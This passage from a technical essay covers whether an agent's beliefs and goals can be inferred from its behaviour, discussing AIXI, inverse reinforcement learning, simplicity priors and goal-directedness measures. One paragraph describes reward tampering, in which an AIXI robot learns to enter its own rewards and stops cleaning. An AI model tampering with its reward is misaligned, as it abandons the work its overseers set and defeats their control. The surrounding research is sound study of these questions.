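| Take the umbrella | 4 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 12.8 | 6.4 |

The second man's utilities are the first man's multiplied by the ratio of the first man's probability to the second's, which is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for rain and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for dry weather. Both men take the umbrella, and they would agree about any other option whose utilities differed by the same factors.

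In general, let $p(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ and $u(s,x)$ the utility of option $x$ in that state. For any other probabilities $q$ that are positive in every state,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,x)=\sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,x)\right].$$

The bracketed term is a new utility function. Combined with the probabilities $q$, it gives every option the same expected utility as before. Choices depend on the product of probability and utility in each state, so they don't determine the two factors separately.

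The exchange is harder when the agent's choice affects the state. Suppose a cyclist thinks that a lock reduces the probability of theft from 0.4 to 0.1, and we want to replace these figures with 0.5 and 0.2. We then have to multiply the utility of theft by 0.8 without the lock and by 0.5 with it, so the new utility of losing the bicycle has to depend on whether it was locked. An observer who is sure that the cyclist does not care whether a stolen bicycle was locked can reject the new probabilities and utilities. In AIXI, however, a history records the actions, so its utility may depend on them.

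### The same exchange in AIXI

The construction in this subsection is worked out from the definitions and does not come from a published source. Suppose AIXI lives for $m$ cycles and gives utility 0 to any history that breaks off earlier. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi,u}=\sum_{h}\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})\,u(h),$$

where $h$ runs over the histories of $m$ cycles whose actions follow $\pi$. Now choose any other universal mixture $\xi'$ and define

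$$u'(h)=\frac{\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})}{\xi'(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})}\,u(h).$$

For every history, $\xi'$ times $u'$ equals $\xi$ times $u$. Every policy therefore has exactly the same value as before.

The two agents also agree after any history, even one that neither agent's own choices would produce. After a history $g$, changing from $\xi,u$ to $\xi',u'$ multiplies the value of every available action by the same factor, $\xi(g)/\xi'(g)$, so the best action stays the best. Although a fault can reveal whether a robot has a dogmatic prior or a policy-matching utility, no fault can distinguish $\xi,u$ from $\xi',u'$.

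The new utility $u'$ is bounded because universal mixtures bound each other up to a constant factor. The old mixture $\xi$ is one of the environments in $\xi'$, with some positive weight $w$. So $\xi'$ is never less than $w\,\xi$, and the ratio in the definition of $u'$ is never more than $1/w$, however long the agent lives. If $u$ lies between 0 and 1, multiplying $u'$ by $w$ brings it back into that range without affecting any choice.

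The dogmatic prior that kept the robot in its room shows how large the change can be. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that mixture is $\xi'=0.5\,\nu+0.05\,\xi$. If the robot stays inside, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give its history the same probability, so the multiplier is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If it opens the door and later receives a reward, $\nu$ gives the history probability 0, so the multiplier is 1/0.05, or 20. A robot with the dogmatic prior and these utilities opens the door whenever ordinary AIXI would. It assigns a much lower probability to a reward outside, but its utilities give such histories eleven times as much weight relative to staying inside.

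The assumption about histories that break off is needed because the chance of breaking off may depend on the agent's last action. If no percept follows that action, the history omits it, so a utility function cannot adjust for that chance. Recording the last action would make the assumption unnecessary.

In an endless interaction, the new utility may violate Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition. With the dogmatic prior, the multiplier is 20 for a robot that leaves after a million steps and then receives a reward, and 1.8 for one that never leaves. The exchange still works if the utility function depends only on the first $m$ cycles.

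Standard AIXI is less exposed to this objection, because its utility has to be the discounted sum of the rewards in its percepts, and $u'$ usually is not such a sum. Even when the reward is fixed, though, behaviour does not reveal the agent's beliefs. A robot that stays indoors may have a dogmatic prior, or it may have learned that the room is the best place to be.

### State-independent utility

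The standard remedy in decision theory is to assume that utility is state-independent, meaning that a prize has the same utility in every state. The woman who bets on the weather then values £1 equally in rain and in dry weather. If she is indifferent between winning £1 if it rains and winning £1 if it stays dry, she must consider the two equally likely. The assumption rules out multiplying her utilities by 0.4 and 1.6, because £1 would then have a different utility in each state.

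Tsakas (2025) points out that the observer has to bring this assumption in from outside. In his example, a woman's husband is completely paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, and an observer wants to know how likely she thinks he is to recover within a year. The value of extra money to her depends on whether he does. If money would be worth twice as much to her if he recovered, and she gives recovery a probability of one third, she is indifferent between betting on it and betting against it. An observer who assumes state-independent utility would conclude that she gives it a probability of one half.

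Her bets cannot show that the observer is wrong, because a woman who gave recovery a probability of one half and valued money equally in both cases would accept and refuse exactly the same bets.

An observer who accepts the assumption must still decide which prizes it applies to. Suppose a euro will be worth either one dollar or two dollars next year, and a trader is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning a dollar in the second. If a dollar has the same utility in both cases, the trader considers them equally likely. If instead a euro has the same utility in both cases, a dollar has half as much utility when it buys only half a euro, so the trader must consider that case twice as likely.

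Another approach is to ask about hypothetical choices. As *Subjective Probabilities for State-Dependent Continuous Utility* (1987) explains, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind showed in 1983 how to recover an agent's probabilities from its actual preferences and the preferences it would have if the states had some stipulated probabilities. Suppose the first man with the umbrella says what he would choose if rain had a probability of 0.5. Compared with these hypothetical choices, his actual choices give 0.4 times as much weight to what happens in the rain and 1.6 times as much to what happens in dry weather. The second factor is four times the first, so he considers dry weather four times as likely as rain. This method works, but it relies on what the man says about choices he does not face, as well as on his behaviour.

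### Many rewards for one policy

Machine learning researchers have studied a version of the problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which the observer knows the environment and wants to find the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal in a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and the action. They found that a large set of reward functions fits the same policy.

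Suppose a robot has two rooms, a kitchen and a hall, and at each step can stay where it is or move to the other room. It always goes to the kitchen and stays there. If the reward depends only on the room, this policy is optimal whenever the kitchen gives at least as much reward as the hall. Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall fit the robot's behaviour, and so do 5 and −3. Rewards of 2 and 2 also fit, because every policy is optimal when the reward is constant.

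Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy from worse ones as widely as possible. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, their rule gives the kitchen a reward of 1 and the hall 0. This avoids the constant reward, but the robot would behave the same way if the kitchen's reward were only slightly higher than the hall's.

Rewards can also differ in a less obvious way. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, and replace the reward $r(s,a)$ with

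$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a]-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This is called potential-based reward shaping. It pays the agent in advance for entering a state with a high $\Phi$ and charges it once it is there. Over an endless run the payments and charges cancel on average, apart from the initial charge $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore changes no choice.

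For example, let $\gamma=0.9$, and let $\Phi$ be 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. An action in the hall that leads to the kitchen earns the robot an extra 9, and the robot loses 10 at the next step. Discounted by one step, that loss is also 9, so the two cancel. Suppose someone then rewires the building so that the same action leaves the robot in the hall. With the original reward, the robot may have no reason to repeat the action. With the shaped reward, it can collect the extra 9 at every step without ever losing the 10. The two rewards therefore predict different behaviour in the new building, although they fit the same behaviour in the old one.

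Economists face the same problem when they infer what people want from a series of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare their methods with those of machine learning. Both fields often use a model in which an agent chooses better actions more often but not always:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ and then following $\pi$. An agent that goes left 73 per cent of the time and right otherwise values left about one unit more than right. An observer learns less from AIXI, because its choice shows only which action has the higher value, not how much higher.

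Even this additional information does not identify the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that one policy in one environment determines the reward only up to shaping, however much data the observer has. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions. In that setting, the reward for anything the agent never does is also undetermined.

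The model is also trivial if the reward is unrestricted. Rawat and Rust note that setting the reward to $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ reproduces any observed policy exactly. This formula resembles the policy-matching utility, but it also works for stochastic policies, as long as every action has positive probability.

These results assume that the observer knows what the agent believes about its environment. If the beliefs are unknown too, behaviour provides far too little information to infer everything. With ten states and two actions, a policy consists of ten numbers, one probability for each state. Specifying the rewards, the beliefs about the next state and the discount factor takes about 200 numbers. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of beliefs when the model omits something that matters. For example,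 a driver who avoids a bridge because he expects a traffic jam may appear to dislike bridges.

Economists usually solve this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, or by fixing part of the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers fixed the whole reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. By also placing some restrictions on the players' beliefs, the researchers could infer how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. The assumption about the reward is plausible in tennis, but few other activities have such a clear goal.

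### Watching the agent in other environments

An observer could test which reward fits by watching the robot in the rewired building. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 theorem by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities differ sufficiently. The theorem assumes that the agent chooses at random in the way described above and that the observer knows its beliefs in each environment.

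Moving AIXI to a new environment would not separate its beliefs from its utility. The move changes its percepts, but its policy already gives an action for every history that any environment could produce. The pairs $\xi,u$ and $\xi',u'$ lead to the same complete policy, so AIXI would behave the same way with either pair in every environment.

Even when an agent's utility is known, its observed behaviour may not be enough to predict its future choices. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows exactly how each treatment affects its patients' blood pressure and outcomes. An observer wants to predict which treatment it would choose for people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

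Two causal models fit everything the observer has seen. One gives the new patients an expected outcome of 0.8 with treatment 1 and 0.2 with treatment 0, so an AI using it should choose treatment 1. The other gives them 0.4 with treatment 1 and 0.8 with treatment 0, so an AI using it should choose treatment 0. The observer can't tell from the observed cases which model the AI uses, because the models differ only about what happens when something other than the patient's own condition sets the blood pressure.

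Before seeing any data, the observer knows only that the AI's estimate of the advantage of treatment 1 lies between −1 and 1. The data narrow that range to between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when such limits are tight enough to exclude a decision. The limits in this example are too wide, because they allow both positive and negative values. With more favourable data, an observer can rule out a choice without knowing which model the AI uses.

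### Goals and errors

So far the agent has chosen the best action given its beliefs, or at least chosen better actions more often. But people make systematic mistakes, and an observer has to separate those mistakes from what people want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function $R$ paired with a planner $p$. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

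Without further assumptions, every reward function fits every policy. One can choose a planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. This result is unsurprising, and the usual response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that this does not help, because some absurd pairs are among the simplest:

- a planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of 0 for everything;
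- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action that follows $\pi$ and 0 for any other;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

The proof compares Kolmogorov complexities. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces $\pi$, so $\pi$ is at most slightly more complex than the pair. A short program can build each absurd pair from $\pi$. An absurd pair is therefore at most a few bits more complex than any other pair that fits, including the true one. The exact number of bits depends on the universal machine, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume one on which these simple operations have short programs.

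They also show that simplicity cannot determine whether someone wants a thing or its opposite. If a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ fit the behaviour, so do $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before applying $p$. Reversing the signs takes only a short program, so the two pairs are about equally simple. For example, a chess player who keeps losing may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose.

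Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because a correct account of human bias would need so much detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's errors would have to include such differences, and people disagree about what counts as an error. The argument is plausible, but the proved results already show that simplicity gives no reason to prefer the true pair to the absurd ones.

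Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about rewards or rationality that do not come from the observations. They think people share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational. They also mention a method they consider promising, which starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour.

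AIXI makes no planning errors, but strange beliefs can have the same effect as planning errors. If the agent's lifetime is finite, a suitable prior can make any deterministic policy the only optimal one. This holds whether the agent maximises or minimises reward, so two agents with opposite goals can behave identically if their priors differ.

### Reading the agent's program

An agent's program can provide evidence that none of these theorems takes into account. Suppose a chess program loses its queen because it searches only two moves ahead. The moves alone would fit either an error or a goal of losing the queen, but the code may show that the program assigns the queen a high value, in which case the loss was an error.

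AIXI is incomputable, but programs can approximate it. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, which learned to play Pacman, has a model that predicts percepts and a separate search procedure that looks for actions with high reward. A reader of the code can examine the predictions without inferring them from the agent's choices. An engineer could also replace the model, keep the reward the same and observe how the choices change. This experiment would produce actual choices of the kind that Karni, Schmeidler and Vind treat as hypothetical.

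These methods work only if the program keeps beliefs and utility separate, and optimal behaviour does not require this. An agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles could store one number for each complete history, the product of the history's probability and utility. It can calculate the best action after any history from these products, without using either the probability or the utility separately. The pairs $\xi,u$ and $\xi',u'$ give the same products, so even a complete reading of this program would not show which pair the agent has.

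## Restricting the utility function

The triviality proofs work because a utility function can score the agent's actions by any rule. Allowing fewer utility functions could block the proofs, but each restriction also rules out goals that an agent might really have. A restriction can be tested on the example of a robot that never opens the door of its room. The restriction achieves little if some permitted utility function still makes staying inside the only optimal policy, whatever lies outside.

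### Reward inside the percept

In Hutter's original AIXI, the discounting is the only part of the utility function that can be chosen. The environment supplies the rewards, so nobody can write a formula that rewards the robot for each step the door stays closed. The robot opens the door whenever doing so has a higher expected reward under its mixture.

Restricting the utility function does not rule out the policy of staying inside. A dogmatic prior can keep the robot inside with the reward unchanged. A supervisor can also reward the robot for staying, but one can test that explanation by stopping those rewards. If the robot then expects more reward outside, it will leave.

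Supporters of reward can appeal to the hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a received signal. Wyeth and Hutter note that theorems about which preferences a sum of rewards can represent typically assume that the future depends only on the current state, but AIXI does not assume this.

This difference matters. DeepMind (2021) studied whether rewards that depend only on the current situation can express certain tasks, such as following any policy from an acceptable set. Suppose a robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its owner accepts any policy that uses the same colour in both rooms. If the kitchen's buttons pay $k_R$ and $k_B$ and the hall's pay $h_R$ and $h_B$, then

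$$(k_R+h_R)+(k_B+h_B)=(k_R+h_B)+(k_B+h_R).$$

The left side adds up what the two acceptable policies earn in each round, and the right side does the same for the two unacceptable ones. The totals are equal, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. This restriction does not apply to AIXI, because its environment may keep a record of the first button and reward a match.

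However, AIXI's only possible goal is to maximize its reward signal. If a supervisor enters rewards for a clean floor and a robot running AIXI finds a way to enter them itself, the robot no longer has a reason to clean. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when an agent has an incentive to interfere with its reward and describes designs that remove the incentive for two kinds of interference.

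### Utility over percepts

A weaker restriction allows the utility to be any function of the percepts, not just a sum of rewards. Two histories with the same percepts must then have the same utility, even if their actions differ. This excludes the policy-matching utility as written, because that function depends directly on the actions.

How much behaviour we exclude by restricting the utility function to percepts depends on what the agent can perceive. Under the indifference prior, actions do not affect the probabilities of percepts, so all policies have the same expected utility for every utility function over percepts. In less extreme cases, the mixture condition applies to percepts. A policy cannot be uniquely optimal if it produces percepts with the same probabilities as a random choice among other policies would.

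If the robot has a camera that shows its own movements, and the image always identifies the action, then the percepts contain a complete record of what the robot did. One can calculate the policy-matching utility from this record, so every deterministic policy is again uniquely optimal for some utility function.

The camera does not have to be reliable. Suppose there are two actions, and at each step, whatever happened before, the image shows the action the agent took with probability 0.9 and the other action with probability 0.1. The utility function subtracts $2^{-t}$ whenever the action in the image at step $t$ differs from the one $\pi$ prescribes after the earlier percepts. The earlier percepts are enough to determine what $\pi$ prescribes, because they determine the earlier actions of an agent that follows $\pi$. At every step, the penalty has probability 0.1 if the agent follows $\pi$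 and 0.9 if it departs from $\pi$, so the agent follows $\pi$.

An agent that knows how its camera works will follow $\pi$ from the start. AIXI has to learn how its camera works, so some of its early actions may differ from $\pi$. But most robots perceive their own movements, and for them the restriction excludes very little.

Restricting the utility function to percepts also excludes some ordinary goals. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa, but may never perceive the result. Her utility function could instead use her estimate of the probability that she saved a life, which does depend on her percepts. This leaves the expected utility of each policy unchanged, but makes her beliefs part of her utility function.

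### Utility over states of the world

Alice cares about the state of the world, but defining utility over states is difficult in AIXI because the hypotheses have no states in common. Each environment is a program with its own way of storing information. One program may have a variable for whether the door is open, another may track the positions of atoms, and a third may compute the next percept from the earlier ones. A utility function that refers to the door variable is undefined in the other two.

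Even when all the hypotheses share the same states, an agent may be unable to learn what to do. In an example of Kosoy's, the first action is right under one hypothesis and the second is right under another. The two hypotheses assign different hidden states, and so different rewards, to the same experience. The agent always receives the same observation, so no experiment can show it which hypothesis is true.

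Kosoy solves both problems by defining a state by its observable consequences. An instrumental state is a complete description of how the environment would respond to anything the agent might do from now on. Two states that would produce the same responses to every policy count as one. An instrumental state is an environment in the sense used for AIXI, except that it starts from the present. Every hypothesis that never stops defines such a state after each history, however its program stores information.

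Suppose a robot has time to look only once, at either the door or the lamp. Two numbers describe its instrumental state: the probability $p$ of seeing the door open if it looks at the door, and the probability $q$ of seeing the lamp lit if it looks at the lamp. The possible states form a square with $p$ on one axis and $q$ on the other.

An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each instrumental state. It must be continuous, and it must also be affine, which means that for any two states $s$ and $s'$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

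$$R(\lambda s+(1-\lambda)s')=\lambda R(s)+(1-\lambda)R(s').$$

The second condition is there because no experiment can distinguish a mixture of two states from a lottery between them. For the robot, the condition allows $R=0.3p+0.7q$ but not $R=pq$.

Kosoy proves that every such function corresponds to an experiment whose average result equals the reward, and that every experiment that is certain to end defines such a function. For example, to estimate $0.3p+0.7q$, the robot can look at the door with probability 0.3 and at the lamp with probability 0.7. It then reports 1 if it sees an open door or a lit lamp, and 0 otherwise.

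The agent can receive the reward without performing the experiment. In another of her examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. Opening a shutter shows the contents but also sets the machinery moving and ruins them. The agent can check its methods occasionally, but it must keep the shutter closed most of the time to have paperclips. Rewarding the agent for the paperclips it sees would encourage it to keep opening the shutter.

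Instrumental reward functions depend on the present state of the environment, not on the history. Kosoy also considers a wider class of functions that can also depend on the history, and notes that for any policy and any prior, some function in this class makes the policy optimal. She suggests that being optimal for an instrumental reward function is a stronger condition and a better model of goal-directed behaviour, but does not prove that it excludes any policy.

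Restricting the utility function to instrumental reward functions can exclude sensible goals as well as perverse ones. For example, a gambler might know how often each of two levers pays, and that earlier pulls never affect later ones. The odds are the same after every pull, so the instrumental state never changes. Every instrumental reward function is therefore constant in this case, and all policies tie. The perverse policy of leaving a lever that has just paid cannot be the only optimal one, but neither can the policy of always pulling the better lever. An instrumental reward function can favour winning only if the winnings go somewhere the gambler could later check, such as a purse.

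The restriction excludes utility functions that depend on actions that leave no trace, but it still allows policy matching if the environment records enough of the agent's history. The following construction applies Kosoy's theorem but is not taken from her post. Suppose the robot's room contains an accurate log of all its actions and percepts, and that one action makes a copy of the log, which the robot can then read. In the experiment, the robot copies the log, picks a whole number $N$ with probability $2^{-N}$, and reads the first $N$ entries of the copy. It reports 0 if entry $N$ exists and departs from $\pi$, and 1 otherwise. The average report is the policy-matching utility $u_\pi$ of the history up to the moment of copying. The experiment is certain to end, because $N$ is always finite, so it defines an instrumental reward function. An agent that is sure its log is accurate and maximises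 the discounted sum of this reward will follow $\pi$, because any departure lowers every later reward.

Kosoy's approach also handles death poorly because it assumes that the interaction never ends. One would have to represent death as a special observation that repeats forever, so all deaths would lead to the same instrumental state and have the same reward. A bodyguard robot that could stop a bullet with its own body would then have no reason to care whether the person it protected survived. Kosoy considers letting the agent go on observing the world after its death without being able to affect it, but she calls this a very fragile construct.

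Someone who wants a robot to value open doors must also turn that wish into a reward for every instrumental state, including states of worlds with nothing like a door. Kosoy suggests choosing the simplest extension of the original reward but leaves the details open. Simplicity again depends on the choice of universal machine.

### Utility over lasting resources

Another restriction, suggested by the gambler's purse, is to let utility depend only on the amounts of a few resources that last and keep their value over time, such as money. This excludes a sudden change in the value of money from Monday to Tuesday, which would otherwise rationalize the Allais choices. But whether this restriction limits behaviour also depends on the available actions.

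Suppose a robot has ten coins. It can make a trade that leaves it with twelve, keep its ten, or throw three away. It then has one more step, in which it may discard any number of coins. The table gives the highest utility the robot can still reach after each first action.

| Utility of the final number of coins | Trade | Keep | Throw away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number itself | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 for exactly 12, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
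| 1 for exactly 10, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for exactly 7, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The trade is at least as good as the alternatives for every utility function over the final number of coins, however erratic. This is because an agent with more coins can still end up with any smaller number. Throwing coins away is sometimes equally good.

If the robot cannot discard coins later, every action is uniquely best for some utility function, even though the permitted functions are the same as before. A robot that wants exactly seven coins must throw three away now, one that wants exactly ten must keep what it has, and one that wants exactly twelve must trade.

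Whether a class of utility functions restricts behaviour depends on attainable utility, the highest expected utility that the agent can still reach after each action. If attainable utility is the same after every available action, every action is optimal and the class excludes nothing. The class excludes an action only if every function in it gives some alternative a higher attainable utility. A constant utility function never does, so one has to exclude constant functions separately.

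The resource test sensibly excludes rocks. *Consequentialists*, a post that sets out Yudkowsky's view of agency, observes that a hundred-dollar bill is useful to almost any agent, but a rock does not respond when a bill is placed on it or taken away. The post also argues that some resources are not merely a matter of taste, because control over factories gives control over many other things, while control over a series of dance steps does not. Factories therefore raise attainable utility for a great many goals, and dance steps raise it for very few.

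Real agents also value other things, such as keeping a promise even when it costs money. Under the resource restriction, either these agents count as bad at pursuing money, or their goals must be added to the list of resources. If the list may include "steps of the dance performed so far", nearly anything can count as a resource.

The restriction can also fail because of the agent's beliefs. A robot that values only coins will stay in its room if it has a dogmatic prior on which leaving means never receiving another coin.

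### Limiting the complexity of the utility function

One might try to exclude policy-matching utilities by allowing only utility functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, since a policy-matching utility has to contain the whole policy.

For a computable policy $\pi$, the complexity of the matching utility $u_\pi$ is almost the same as that of $\pi$. Given a program for $\pi$, a short additional routine goes through a history, compares each action with the one $\pi$ prescribes, and subtracts the penalties. In the other direction, a program for $u_\pi$ reveals the policy. To find $\pi(h)$, extend the history $h$ by each possible action in turn, followed by some fixed percept, and calculate the utility of each extended history. The action with the highest utility is the one that $\pi$ prescribes, because every other action incurs a penalty. Both routines have a fixed length, so

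$$|K(u_\pi)-K(\pi)|\le c$$

for a constant $c$ that does not depend on the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that choosing the highest-scoring action requires little more than a loop and a comparison in most programming languages.

A limit on the utility function's complexity greatly reduces the number of action sequences that can be uniquely optimal. There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of at most $n$ bits, and in any one deterministic environment each utility function makes at most one action sequence uniquely optimal. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ possible sequences, and with a limit of 60 bits at most 2.3 per cent of them could be uniquely optimal.

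But the excluded sequences are the complicated ones, and doing nothing is simple. The utility function that assigns 1 to a history without any movement and less to every other history takes only slightly more bits to describe than the policy of never moving. Any complexity limit loose enough to allow ordinary goals also allows this function. *Consequentialists* claims that a rock has no simple utility function, only a trivial one, but the trivial one is simple too. For the same reason, the limit allows the robot's policy of never opening the door.

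### When a goal shortens the description

A better reason to deny that the rock has a goal is that assigning it one does not help describe its behaviour. On this stronger test, a goal explains behaviour only if a description of the goal and a planner together is shorter than a description of the policy.

If a strong chess player's moves fit the goal of winning, a goal and a planner can describe them using only the rules of chess, a definition of checkmate and a method of searching through possible moves. A description without search would have to list good replies to a huge number of positions. The instruction to do nothing fully describes the rock's behavior, and adding any planner would make that description longer. The figures below are invented.

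| | Description without search, in bits | Goal and planner, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Chess player | 1,000,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Rock | 20 | 220 |

Describing a weaker player requires the goal, the planner and a list of typical mistakes. The goal still helps if the list is much shorter than a description of the player that doesn't use search.

The comparison works only if the direct description of the policy cannot use search. If any program may describe the policy, the shortest one can contain the goal and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison of complexities implies that a goal and planner together can then be shorter than the shortest program for the policy by at most a constant. By this measure, the chess player's policy also takes about 5,000 bits, so the test does not distinguish the player from the rock.

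AIXI's own planner is an exception because it is incomputable. Combining it with a simple goal may produce a policy that no program can compute. The exception has no practical use, since an observer cannot run the planner either.

One can rescue the test by counting running time as well as length, or by restricting the direct descriptions to simple reactions. A short program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game would take far too long to finish. An observer with limited time can use the goal of winning to predict strong moves without working through the player's program.

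### Simple goals and simple policies

The same issue affects a common defence of utility theory. Proponents of this defence concede that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argue that preferring simple beliefs and utilities leads to different predictions from preferring simple policies.

Suppose a commuter who has driven the same route to work for years finds the road closed. The simplest policy that fits his past behaviour may be a list of turns, which would take him up to the barrier. The simplest goal that fits is getting to work, which predicts that he will look for another road. People seem to pursue goals in this way in unusual situations when they have time to think, while habits predict their routine behaviour well.

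If programs can run for any length of time, a preference for simple policies and a preference for simple goals can differ only by a bounded amount. A program that contains beliefs, a utility function and a computable planner is also a program for a policy, and the policy-matching utility turns any computable policy back into a goal. The shortest description of a policy as a program and its shortest description in terms of a goal therefore differ in length by at most a constant.

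The constant can still matter. If it is 200 bits, the two observers may begin with odds that differ by a factor of $2^{200}$, and their predictions may converge only after they have seen a lot of behaviour. They may not see enough, since the commuter's road may close only once. The defence therefore holds for predictions from limited data, and also if the observer penalises slow programs or forbids utility functions that read actions, but it does not follow from a preference for short programs alone.

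The constant also depends on the language. Goals take few bits to describe in a language with a built-in command for planning, but without that command an observer must write out the planner first. Armstrong and Mindermann note that for any pair of planner and reward, some language encodes that pair as the single symbol 0.

*Consequentialists* accepts this dependence and compares it to choosing a universal machine for Solomonoff induction, where people find suitable machines in practice. The comparison is fair for an observer that only predicts, but it is less reassuring for AIXI because AIXI's actions determine which data it sees.

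### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have turned the idea behind the stronger test into measurements. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that one may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict it.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. A device maps its inputs directly to outputs, while an agent acts to achieve a goal and sometimes makes mistakes. If $M_g$ is the probability that a weighted mixture of agents gives to the observed actions, and $M_d$ is the probability that a mixture of devices gives to them, then with even prior odds

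$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

The test used an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices reacted only to the cell in front of them and their own last move.

| Movement | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
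| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

These verdicts agree with common sense, partly because the list of goals was short. Had it included going in circles, the first object might have looked like an agent too. Orseau and colleagues note that with a Solomonoff prior over reward functions, their method would amount to inverting AIXI, inferring the reward from the behaviour. But a Solomonoff prior over devices contains an interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device makes the description longer by at most the length of that interpreter. They suggest a prior that also penalises long computations, which greatly weakens this effect.

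MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a policy's actions by supposing that the policy pursues a given utility function $U$ than by guessing at random. To avoid assuming a perfect agent, they consider every level of expected utility that some policy can reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible. If $\Pi_U$ is the set of these model policies, the score is

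$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right].$$

Here $D$ runs over the decisions, $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is the information available at a decision, and $n_D$ is the number of options. The average is over what actually happens under $\pi$.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best model policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log probability for the mouse's choice is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always avoids it, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the position of the cheese.

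MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function does not change the score, that a uniformly random policy scores 0, and that a policy scores 0 for any utility function it cannot affect. They also ran experiments in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. When they raised the share of the agent's actions that were random from 10 to 90 per cent, its score for the grid's reward fell from 2.4 to below 0.01.

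In a further experiment, they enlarged the goal region and measured policies optimal for each size. They calculated one score for the actual reward and another for the best-fitting utility function over states that a neural network could find.

| Length of the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
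| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent was trying. The network's score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the region, and a narrower goal predicts this well. For the smallest region, the network's score is lower than the score for the actual reward. This is possible because the network's search can miss the best utility function, so its score is only a lower bound.

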